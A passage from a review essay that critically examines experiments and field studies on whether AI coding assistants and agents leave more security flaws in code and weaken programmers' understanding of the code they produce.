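The direct way to find out is to give people the same task, let a random half use an assistant, and compare the finished code. The comparison measures the defects that remain after people have tested and checked their own work, so it covers the first three premises of the argument for concern together.

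### Five short security tasks

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers analysed the work of 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates and 15% professionals. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant that ran on Codex and 14 to work without one. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web. The researchers dropped one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague.

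| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

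On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure code less often than people without one. Some solutions were partly secure, didn't run, or were impossible to judge.

The gap was clearest for encryption, where 17 of the 33 people with the assistant handed in an insecure solution, compared with 2 of the 14 without it. Some used ciphers that are easy to break, such as swapping each letter for another. The gap remained among solutions that encrypted and decrypted correctly, with 12 of 22 insecure with the assistant and 1 of 11 without it.

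In the folder task, a program had to open files inside a folder called `/safedir` and refuse all others. The assistant often suggested checking whether the file's address began with `/safedir`. But `/safedir/../passwords.txt` also begins that way, and the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the program would open a file outside the permitted folder. People who avoided this mistake either already knew about it or learned about it on the web, and Perry and colleagues suggest that those with an assistant may have searched the web less.

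One participant got message-signing code that was missing a line to load a library. The participant used the error message to work out what was missing, wrote some tests, and submitted the code when it passed them. The code was insecure, but the tests checked only whether it worked.

These numbers are less solid than the paper's fame suggests. The control group had 14 people, so each person accounts for 7 percentage points. When the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for people's background, the odds of a secure solution were about half as high with the assistant, with a *p*-value of 0.056. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 6% of such experiments, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. The paper also reports the database results inconsistently. In the text, the researchers report that 7% of the control group (one person) had insecure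 solutions, and they call the difference significant. The results table gives 21% (three people), and with that figure the difference could easily be due to chance.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their solutions more secure, on average, than people without it did. People who trusted the assistant more tended to do worse. In the folder task, those who wrote insecure code rated their trust in the assistant on security at 4.0 on average, while the four who wrote secure code rated it at 1.5.

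People who did well with the assistant tended to edit its code, and 87% of the secure solutions contained significant edits. These people also gave the assistant more context, such as the first line of the function they wanted, or asked it for small helper functions. People with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's suggestions for the encryption task, compared with 22% for everyone else.

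Some people also raised the "temperature", a setting that makes the model choose less likely continuations more often. On the encryption task, 20% of those who did so wrote insecure code, compared with 70% of those who left it at zero. The higher temperature may have helped, because a model at zero keeps to the most common pattern, which may be unsafe. But people who adjust settings are probably more comfortable with programming tools, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

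### A shopping list in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 people, nearly all of them students, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Half got suggestions from Codex as they typed. Three of the researchers then checked the code by hand for weaknesses, without knowing whose it was.

Sandoval and colleagues found that the assisted group had fewer severe weaknesses per line, by up to 22%. They had chosen a 10% increase in advance as the largest they would tolerate, and they tested whether their data ruled out anything worse. For severe weaknesses per line, the data did rule it out in functions that compiled (*p* = 0.04), but the result fell just short of the usual standard in functions that also passed the tests (*p* = 0.06). Others often misreport the 10% limit as an observed increase in security bugs,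 as Klemmer and colleagues do.

Counting per function gives a slightly different picture:

| | Without Codex | With Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 139 | 204 |
| Severe weaknesses in them | 290 | 451 |
| Severe weaknesses per function | 2.09 | 2.21 |

The assisted students produced about 6% more severe weaknesses per function than the unassisted students, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They produced 56% more in total, mainly because they completed nearly 50% more functions.

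Sandoval and colleagues also traced the source of the weaknesses in the assisted group's code. The students had written about 60% of the code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the weaknesses. The rest came from Codex's suggestions, which the students had accepted with or without edits. A line from Codex was therefore about as likely to be faulty as a line from a student. The researchers also had Codex write the whole program and audited five of the results. They found 2.02 severe weaknesses per function, which was close to the students' rate.

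Suggestions did spread particular mistakes. One was failing to give a list its own copy of each item's name, which it needs because the program may later reuse the memory that held the original. Of 24 assisted students who made this mistake, 17 first saw it in a suggestion. Others made it themselves, and Codex then often suggested code that repeated it.

### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
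|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 with assistant, 14 without | 29 with assistant, 29 without |
| Model | A larger Codex model | A smaller, faster Codex model |
| Languages | Python, JavaScript and C | C |
| Work | Short tasks about security | One program with 11 functions |
| Time | Up to two hours | Two weeks |
| Main measure | Share of solutions that were secure | Weaknesses per line of code |

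The choice of task probably matters most. To encrypt a text, a programmer has to choose a cipher and a library, and one bad choice makes the whole solution insecure. A programmer without an assistant has to look these up and may see a warning in the documentation, whereas an assistant supplies the choice directly. The shopping list task involved few choices of that kind. The main risk there was forgetting checks, which the students did constantly with or without help, so an assistant could hardly make the code much worse.

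Perry and colleagues' own C task supports this explanation, since it was the only task on which the assistant did no clear harm. But the experiment had no cryptography task in C and no number-formatting task in Python, so it can't show whether the language or the type of work was responsible.

Perry and colleagues found more harm even though they used the more powerful model. The studies also measured security differently. A student who fixes one of three weaknesses in a function improves a per-line score, but the function still counts as insecure on a measure that classes it as either secure or insecure.

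Both experiments were small, and their results conflict less than the headlines do. Both results would be consistent with assistants making code moderately worse on security tasks and having roughly no effect on low-level C.

### Copilot at the places where programmers had gone wrong

Researchers can avoid recruiting participants by comparing a model's code with code that people have already written. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, took 153 vulnerabilities from the histories of C and C++ projects. For each one, they cut the file off just before the faulty lines and let Copilot continue.

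Copilot repeated the vulnerability in 51 cases (33.3%) and wrote the project's later correction in 39 (25.5%). In the other 63 it wrote different code, which the researchers did not check for safety. Copilot repeated the mistake more often than it wrote the correction when the flaw was a missing input check, and less often when it was an arithmetic overflow.

Asare and colleagues' method can't support their conclusion that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, because every case they tested, as in SusVibes, was one that a person had got wrong. Suppose programmers write 1,000 functions and make a mistake in 10 of them. A model that repeats a third of those mistakes makes about 3. If it also makes a mistake in 7 of the 990 functions that the programmers got right, a rate of only 0.7%, it is no better than they are, but this method would not detect those 7 mistakes. Copilot may also have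 seen the corrected projects during training.

### Trials with newer assistants

In a later study, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2024), the same three researchers, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, had 25 participants, mostly graduate students, solve one problem in C with Copilot and another without it. On the easier problem, the median security score was 82 out of 100 both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. The researchers suggest that Copilot helps more when people are struggling, which is plausible, but with about ten people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

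In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional developers, who each did one task with a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4o and one without it. One task was to write a program that opened a secure connection to a server. The other was to write a program that got a user's permission through Google to count the unread messages in their inbox. The researchers told everyone that they would evaluate the code's security.

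Nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. A program that opens a secure connection must check that it has reached the right server, or an attacker can pose as that server. None of the 44 programs did this. Most also allowed outdated versions of the security protocol (18 of 22 with Copilot and 19 of 22 without).

Everyone in the trial wrote insecure code, so it couldn't show much about whether Copilot made security worse. It did show a large effect on whether the code worked. With Copilot, 20 of 22 people got the inbox task working, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 people without it, in an average of 62 minutes. Copilot didn't make any given program noticeably less secure, but it doubled the number of insecure programs that worked well enough to be used and could therefore expose someone's inbox.

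Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They hired 159 software developers through a freelancing site to write the login and link-saving functions of a small website in Python. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. They asked all the developers to pay attention to security, and checked the 138 working solutions for five flaws.

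| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure storage of passwords | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Visitors can plant scripts in a page | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Other sites can forge a user's requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |

On average, developers avoided 1.81 of the five flaws without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the difference between paid Gemini and no AI came close (*p* = 0.065). Jost and colleagues had planned for a sample big enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. They also relied on participants to report which tools they used, and excluded 7 people from the group without AI who admitted to using it.

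On average, people with the assistant did better in this trial, so it is not evidence of harm. The gain was largest for password storage, where Copilot had done badly in 2021. But even the group with the paid version of Gemini left more than half of the flaws in. More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, and several described checking Gemini's suggestions against what they knew.

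The later trials don't clearly repeat the finding that assistants make people overconfident. On a seven-point scale, Jost and colleagues' participants rated the security of their code at 5.2 without AI and about 5.4 to 5.5 with it. Of the 22 people who did the secure connection task without Copilot, only 3 recognised that their code was insecure, compared with 1 of the 22 who had Copilot. People seem to overrate the security of their code whether or not a model helped write it.

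### No adequate trial with agents

All of these experiments tested completion tools or chat assistants. No trial large enough to detect a moderate difference seems to have compared the security of code that people produce with and without current coding agents. The older results may not apply to agents, which are better at programming than Codex was and can test their own work, but also write much more code between human decisions.

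Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose each participant does one task, and a fraction *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other write secure code. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. If 50% are secure in one group and 40% in the other, *n* is about 385. Perry and colleagues' control group had 14. Giving everyone several tasks would reduce the number, but professionals are expensive and hard to recruit.

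Two other recent papers don't answer the question. *Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risks and recommends precautions but reports no experiment. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes interviews and coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, all of whom used assistants, so it has no comparison group.

In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, researchers describe a study of their own that comes closer to everyday use. They examined 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of them (about 2%). They conclude that such code is about as likely to be vulnerable as code written by developers. But the developers' code wasn't written for the same requests, so the rates could match only because one set of tasks was easier. The 2% is also hard to interpret because many of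 the pieces were incomplete fragments, one of them a single line that logged a message, and the researchers examined by hand only what automatic scanners had flagged.

### What a fair human baseline is

In a fair comparison, people with and without a model have the same task, time, review and expertise. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) shows how easily studies fail to meet these conditions. One study analysed over 500,000 samples, but gave the models only each function's first line and description, taken from the finished human code, which is not what the programmers had started from. Another compared human and model solutions to the same 72 tasks, but a single person wrote all the human solutions.

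The instructions have to match on security as well as on what the program should do. The instructions in most of the trials above said that security mattered, which everyday requests often don't mention. Egli and Balebako also recommend testing whether code works before judging its security. That is sensible for comparing finished programs, but it hides the effect that Mousavi and colleagues found, where an assistant increased the number of programs that worked but were insecure. A trial should therefore report both the share of working programs that are insecure and the number of working but insecure programs per person who started.

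Time is harder to equalise, because an assistant saves some. In the inbox task, people with Copilot finished 39 minutes sooner on average, and could have spent those minutes on a security review. Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot to review the code. In the connection task, it corrected 13 of 14 outdated protocol settings and added the missing server check in 42% of cases, but it left several flaws in the inbox task untouched. A trial that gives both groups the same total time shows what people could achieve with an assistant, while one that lets everybody stop when they like shows what they would probably do in practice.

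Participants in a trial should have the same expertise as the people who will use the tool, so the right baseline for a shop owner who vibe codes a booking page is a shop owner without a model. If that person would produce nothing, the trial has no second program to compare for security.

Both people's code and an agent's code should also go through the same review, by reviewers who don't know which is which. In many companies, a colleague reads a programmer's code before it joins the main program. A study would be biased toward people if it compared that reviewed code with an agent's first draft, and toward the agent if it compared the agent's reviewed code with a student's first draft.

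## Whether users understand the code they generate

The trials in the previous section judged code when people submitted it, but most software stays in use after that, and someone has to correct and extend it. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) cites estimates that programmers spend 52% to 70% of their maintenance time working out what existing code does.

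Take a function that an online shop uses to calculate what a customer pays:

```
def amount_due(prices, member):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total = total - 10
    if member:
        total = total * 0.9
    return round(total, 2)
```

Somebody can feel that they understand this function and be wrong, so it is better to define understanding by what a person can do. A person who understands the function can do four things:

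- Explain its purpose. It takes 10 off orders above 100, then takes a tenth off for members.
- Predict the effect of a change. If the two discounts swapped places, a member who buys goods worth 105 would pay 94.50 instead of 85.50, because the member discount would bring the total below 100 first.
- Find a planted fault. If somebody has changed `>` to `<`, small orders get the discount and large ones don't.
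- Extend the program, for instance by adding vouchers.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Whoever wrote the prompt probably knows what the function is for but may not be able to find the fault. Adding vouchers also requires knowing why the shop gives the discount, which isn't in the code. That reason determines whether to subtract a voucher before or after the check for 100.

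### Programs as theories

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought this kind of knowledge was the real product of programming. In his 1985 essay "Programming as Theory Building", he argues that the people who build a program form a theory of it, which the code and documentation record only in part. By a theory he means an ability more than a set of statements. Programmers who have it can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with and why each part of the code is the way it is, and they can see how a new demand fits into the existing program.

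Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. One group of programmers wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the code, full documentation and the first group's advice, but several times they proposed patches that ignored facilities the compiler already had. The first group saw at once how to do the same thing simply. Other programmers later worked on the compiler without that advice, and after some years their additions had made its original design largely ineffective.

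Naur concluded that a program dies when the people who hold its theory leave, and that nobody can fully revive it from the text alone. This seems too strong, since he had few examples and programmers do take over old systems, although slowly and with mistakes. But his view explains why generated code might be a special case. If an agent writes a program for somebody who never reads it, the program may be dead from the start, in Naur's sense.

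### Cognitive debt

Researchers now use the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between how well people understand a program and how well they need to understand it for their work. The name follows "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts in code that save time now but add work later. Cognitive debt depends on the work as well as the person. A shop owner who can't explain the shop's discount function has little cognitive debt until they need to change the function, for example to accept vouchers.

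The term can apply to a person or to a team. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses it for the erosion of a team's shared understanding, while *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) studies individuals. If only one of five programmers understands the payment code, the other four have a debt if they need to change it alone, but the team can manage until that programmer leaves.

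Understanding a program also differs from learning a skill. A Python expert may know nothing about a Python program that an agent just wrote, and a beginner may thoroughly understand their own small program but be unable to write another. The experiments below all test individuals, but some test skills and others test knowledge of a particular program.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects how well programmers learn a new library. They recruited 52 people, most of them freelance or professional developers, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio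 without AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the total (Shen and Tamkin give 17%). The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). The effect size *d*, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.74. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. People with the assistant were not significantly faster, but all of them finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it did not.

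The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without the assistant had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, so they had practised the skill those questions tested.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
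|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who asked good questions may have been more interested or more able. The table also shows that nine of the 25 people whose recordings were available never asked the assistant to write code, so the experiment was only partly about generated code.

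Other trials of learning with AI have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 participants' later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gains came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, people who had used an assistant did worse afterwards without it (*d* of about 0.42), mainly those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Asking an assistant for finished work therefore seems riskier for learning than asking for explanations or hints.

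### Changing an unfamiliar program

Programmers have traditionally had to work out how an existing program fits together before adding a feature to it. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested whether people still do this when they have Copilot. They gave 15 graduate students a sports-tracking web application of 3,818 lines and had them add one feature without Copilot and then another with it. After each feature, the students answered eight questions about the application, such as how it would behave without a certain block of code.

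With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on the questions with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.59).

An experiment with 15 people can't show that Copilot has no effect on understanding, since it could have missed a moderate gain or loss. Everyone also used Copilot second, after spending half an hour in the application, and that familiarity probably accounts for some of the improvement in tests passed. It should have raised the scores on the questions too, so it is a little worrying that they didn't rise, although some students may have been tired by then.

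Individual students' results show that working code is no longer good evidence of understanding. One student copied Copilot's first solution and passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions. A teacher or manager who looked only at the tests would have thought this was the best work in the group.

Students who scored higher on the questions tended to go back to look at the code after writing some. They did this 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for lower-scoring students, who spent more of their time reading Copilot's responses. Looking back may have helped the higher-scoring students understand the code, or they may have already understood it and known better where to look.

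### Understanding a program one has just built

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students about their own code. The students each built a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. One group used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students wrote most of the code themselves or adapted the snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The agent group finished sooner and built more accurate games.

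The students then answered 12 questions about the code they had just submitted. They had not known that they would be questioned, and they could see only the snippets included in the questions.

| Type of question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
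| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent group did much worse overall, with *d* above 0.80. These students could barely recognise their own programs on the second type of question, where guessing would give 50%.

The last row shows that the groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is closer to what maintenance requires than recognising a snippet. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how the website behaves. The first explanation is doubtful, since both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong. However, each student answered at most three such questions, so the measure is coarse. The experiment shows that agent users knew less about what their code contained and what its parts were for, but not that they were worse at predicting what it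 would do.

The amount of code may also explain some of the gap. The agent group's JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group, so agent users had more code to remember. They had also spent less time with it.

Reading the agent's changes may not give users as good an understanding of the code as writing it themselves. The seven students who approved changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, while the six who let the agent make changes without their approval answered 62% correctly. The first group had also done better on a web programming test before the experiment, yet their 78% was still below the chatbot group's average of about 84%.

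### Why the agent users' advantage reversed

Finally, the students had 20 minutes to extend their games, this time all with only the chatbot. They had to let a player win by holding all four corners, colour the symbols, and add a reset button. The agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.71), although it should have struggled if understanding mattered.

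Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancelled out. The agent group began with more complete games, which helped because new features often depend on old ones. A student whose game couldn't yet place symbols on the board, for example, got no marks for colouring them. But the agent group also understood their games less well, which made the code harder to extend. A statistical model gives these estimates of how using the agent changed the extension score:

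| Part of the effect | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More accurate first version | +17.7 |
| Weaker understanding of the code | −20.4 |
| Everything else | +6.5 |
| Total | +3.8 |

Comparing students whose first versions were equally accurate removes the first part and leaves 6.5 − 20.4, or about −14 points. The agent users' small advantage therefore becomes a disadvantage.

This reversal is weaker evidence than the answers to the questions. The researchers assigned the tools at random, but they could not assign how accurate the first version was or how well each student understood it. A chatbot user whose game was as good as an agent user's was probably a better programmer or tried harder, which would also have made them better at extending the game. The model adjusts for scores on the earlier test of web programming, but a 12-question test can't measure every difference in ability.

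For somebody who wants a working program and one more feature, the relevant measure is the total, which shows no harm. But the students made only one round of changes. The result might be different for a program that is changed many times, because the better start helps only once, while each change requires some understanding of the code.

The students themselves knew that the agent had left them with a weaker understanding. Most still preferred it to the chatbot, although they liked the idea of switching between the two.

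### Finding planted faults

The argument for concern depends most on whether people can find faults in code after accepting it. Oertel and colleagues tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with the help of a chat model, Qwen3-32B. For a third method, they only read the description. The researchers checked that all the code passed their tests. They then planted faults in it, for instance by turning a plus into a minus or reversing a condition, and asked the participants to find them. (There were four faults in each method that a participant had produced and five in the unseen one.)

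| | Written by hand | Produced with the model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

People found 88.5% of the faults in their own code and 80% of those in code they had produced with the model, and they spent 20% less time searching their own code. This detection rate corresponds to *m* in the first section's product of fractions, the share of remaining defects that maintainers find, and it was lower for generated code, as the argument predicts. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the difference between the two kinds of code was only just significant (*p* = 0.043) when the researchers combined speed and success into one measure and adjusted for people's experience.

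Participants did far better on code they had produced with the model than on code they had never seen. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them together evidently gave them a partial understanding. Those who relied more on the model, keeping more of its lines and pasting more of the task description into their prompts, benefited less and took longer to find each fault.

The model also saved time. Participants took about 14 and a half minutes to produce a method with it and nearly 25 minutes without it, and their search for faults took only half a minute longer when they had used it. Whether the time saved outweighs the extra missed faults depends on how much damage those faults would do.

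The design of the experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of handwritten code. The researchers planted the faults after the participants had finished, so anyone who remembered writing a plus would notice a minus in its place. Participants said they had recognised from memory 59% of the faults they found in their own code, compared with 34% of those they found in the model's code. But a model's own mistakes are there from the start, so nobody can find them by noticing that the code has changed. The experiment is therefore a better guide to faults from later edits than to faults in the generated code itself.

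### How far the experiments carry over

All of these experiments used models that are now old or were already small. Participants spent at most an hour on a program and were questioned within minutes of finishing. People who use current agents often get a whole application at once, so they have more code to understand. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of skill to be greater with agents, since people no longer have to think about how to phrase each request.

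The gap could also narrow with time, because programmers forget their own code. A year later, they may find a handwritten function nearly as unfamiliar as a generated one. If so, the advantage that Oertel and colleagues measured is largest at first. Retesting the same people after several months would help to settle this.

### Evidence of little or no harm

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, participants who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had access to it, and struggled to answer questions about the code and to apply what they had learned to new tasks.

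A sample of 21 people is too small to be very reassuring. A study that compares two separate groups needs about 63 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (*d* = 0.5). An experiment in which everyone works under both conditions needs fewer people, but usually still more than 21. Balepur and colleagues found a large effect, which their sample was large enough to detect.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial that gives stronger evidence on a slightly different question, whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to extend. Nearly all of its 151 participants were professional developers. In the first phase, 76 of them added a feature to a web application for finding recipes, 39 with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, the other 75 each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

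The developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to extend it, compared with 173 for those who received unassisted code. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.56), and the data are compatible with AI-assisted code taking anywhere from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. The quality of the extended code didn't differ significantly either. This is good evidence against AI assistance making code drastically harder to maintain, but it doesn't rule out a moderate slowdown, since 38 minutes is more than a fifth of the other group's median time.

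The trial doesn't contradict the experiments on people's own code, because nobody in the second phase had written the code they received. In Naur's terms, both groups started without the theory of the program, and neither could draw on what the original authors had understood. This is a realistic test for companies where programmers constantly take over each other's work, and it suggests that an author's weaker understanding may matter less than expected. But in most companies a programmer who inherits code can ask its author about it, which helps less if the author never understood it.

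The results also predate widespread use of agents. Borg and colleagues ran the trial in late 2024, and 12 of the 39 developers who used AI in the first phase used it only sometimes. These developers generally shaped the code themselves. Orlanski and colleagues found that agents extending their own code over many stages tend to concentrate logic in a few complicated functions. Such code may be harder to take over.

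### The comparison with compilers and libraries

Programmers already depend on much software that they don't understand. Few could explain how their compiler works, and hardly anyone reads the instructions it produces. Programmers also use libraries for encryption, dates and images without reading the code. A defender of vibe coding can argue that generated code is just another layer of such software, and that people also objected to compilers before they learned to trust them.

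Nobody needs to understand every part of the software they use. But programmers have specific reasons to trust compilers and popular libraries, and they can check whether those reasons apply to generated code.

Programmers can rely on compilers partly because public documents define what each statement in a programming language means, and these definitions change slowly. A programmer who writes `total > 100` knows what the compiled program should do, and if it does something else, the compiler is wrong. English prompts have no such definitions. "Give members a tenth off large orders" doesn't specify what counts as large, or whether delivery charges count towards the total. The model has to pick an interpretation, and a user who neither reads nor tests the code won't know which one it picked.

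People find faults sooner in code that is widely used. Suppose a library and a generated program each have a fault that shows up once in 10,000 uses. If people use the library a million times a day, they run into the fault about 100 times on the first day, and somebody will probably report it. If a shop uses its generated program 20 times a day, the fault shows up about once in 500 days.

Popular libraries also usually have identifiable maintainers, who can fix a flaw once for everyone and publish a warning in the CVE register. The only maintainer of a vibe-coded program is typically the person who asked for it. That person may be unable to fix it without another agent, and nobody will warn them about its flaws.

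The comparison between a model and a compiler fails on repeatability. A compiler that translates the same program twice with the same settings produces instructions that do the same thing, so programmers can discard them and keep only the source code. A model can write two different programs from the same prompt, so programmers cannot safely discard the generated code and keep only the prompt. Once written, however, a generated function runs as repeatably as one that a person wrote, so the comparison with a library still holds on this point.

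Many libraries don't meet these standards either. Some have a single volunteer maintainer, and wide use doesn't expose every fault. The Log4j flaw, for example, went unnoticed for about eight years. This is a reason to be more careful with obscure libraries rather than less careful with generated code. It also suggests that libraries and generated code differ only in degree, and that a generated package could earn the same trust as any other if thousands of people used it and someone competent maintained it.

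Programmers can already treat generated code as most of them would treat a library function, provided it has a clear job and little connection to the rest of the program. If a model writes a function that converts dates from one format to another, the programmer can say exactly what should go in and come out, test it on thousands of dates, and replace it without changing anything else. They need to know what the function does, but not how it works.

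Testing is a poor substitute for understanding when code contains decisions about a particular business, such as who may see which records or which customers get a refund. No standard defines the right behaviour, and often the only complete statement of the rules is the code itself. A shop's discount function may be short enough to test on every order the shop has ever taken, but those tests can't show whether a voucher should be deducted before or after the function checks the total against 100. Somebody at the shop still has to know what the discount is for.

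## Defects and incidents in released software

Defects in released software got past whatever testing and reading the code received, so counting them should be the most direct way to learn whether generated code leaves more defects than human code. But it is hard to know which code a model wrote, because most generated code is not labeled.

Some coding agents sign their work. Claude Code, for example, often adds a line to a commit that names Claude as co-author. But developers can delete these lines, and a signed commit may also contain a person's edits. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for agents' work in security repairs, also warns that the information in a commit is self-declared and that a tool can share its name with a person. (Claude and Devin are both names of coding agents.)

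Agents can also leave traces elsewhere in a project. A `.claude` folder suggests that somebody used Claude Code but doesn't show which lines it wrote. Copilot's completions leave no trace, so researchers have searched for comments such as "written by GitHub Copilot". People who write such comments may not be typical Copilot users.

Other researchers compare projects before and after an AI tool's settings file appears. The file shows that somebody set the tool up, but not that they kept using it, and projects without the file may be using other AI tools.

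When the marks that identify machine-generated code are missing, a count of defects in that code will be too low. The effect on the defect rate is harder to predict, because developers who leave the marks in may be more or less careful than those who remove them.

### Two hundred public applications

The most detailed evidence on vibe coding comes from Deng, Fan and Meng's *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions, and found 74,800 projects. They dropped those that were very small, very large or not really applications, then kept only projects that an agent had started and in which signed commits made up at least 90% of both the commits and the lines.

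This left 9,041 applications. The median one had about 8,250 lines of code and about eight days between its first and last commits. Nearly all were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the internet. Deng and colleagues chose 200 of the live ones at random.

Two coding agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, audited every application. After merging duplicate reports, the researchers had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent tried to work out how an attacker could exploit each one and sent harmless probes to the live sites. Two of the researchers then examined the remaining 1,287 and confirmed 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

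The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications (91%), and the average was about six. They rated 66% of the flaws critical or high severity. One application, a platform for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information.

The 91% includes applications with only mild flaws, such as keeping poor records of suspicious activity, so the figures for particular types of flaw are more informative. In 64% of the applications, people could see or do things that should have been off limits to them. Injection flaws, such as SQL injection, affected 54%, and 51.5% had faulty login checks.

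Deng and colleagues audited no applications written by people, so their study doesn't show that people would have done better. Alongside their own rates, they print those of OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on web security, which found broken access control in only 3.74% of applications. The researchers warn against comparing this figure directly with their own rate for vibe-coded applications, which is 17 times as high. The two datasets cover different software and were produced by different methods. Four audits of the source code followed by human inspection could easily find flaws that a routine scan would miss. A fair test would put 200 human-written web applications of similar size and age through the same audit.

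### How the flaws got in

Deng and colleagues read the code and its history to see how each flaw arose. They attribute 160 of the flaws (13.5%) to memory defects, where the agent loses track of a security task during development. In one application, an agent added a check for access keys and applied it to new requests, but left 11 older functions unprotected. In another, the login code contained a note to add a password check once the database had a column for passwords. Nobody added the check, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

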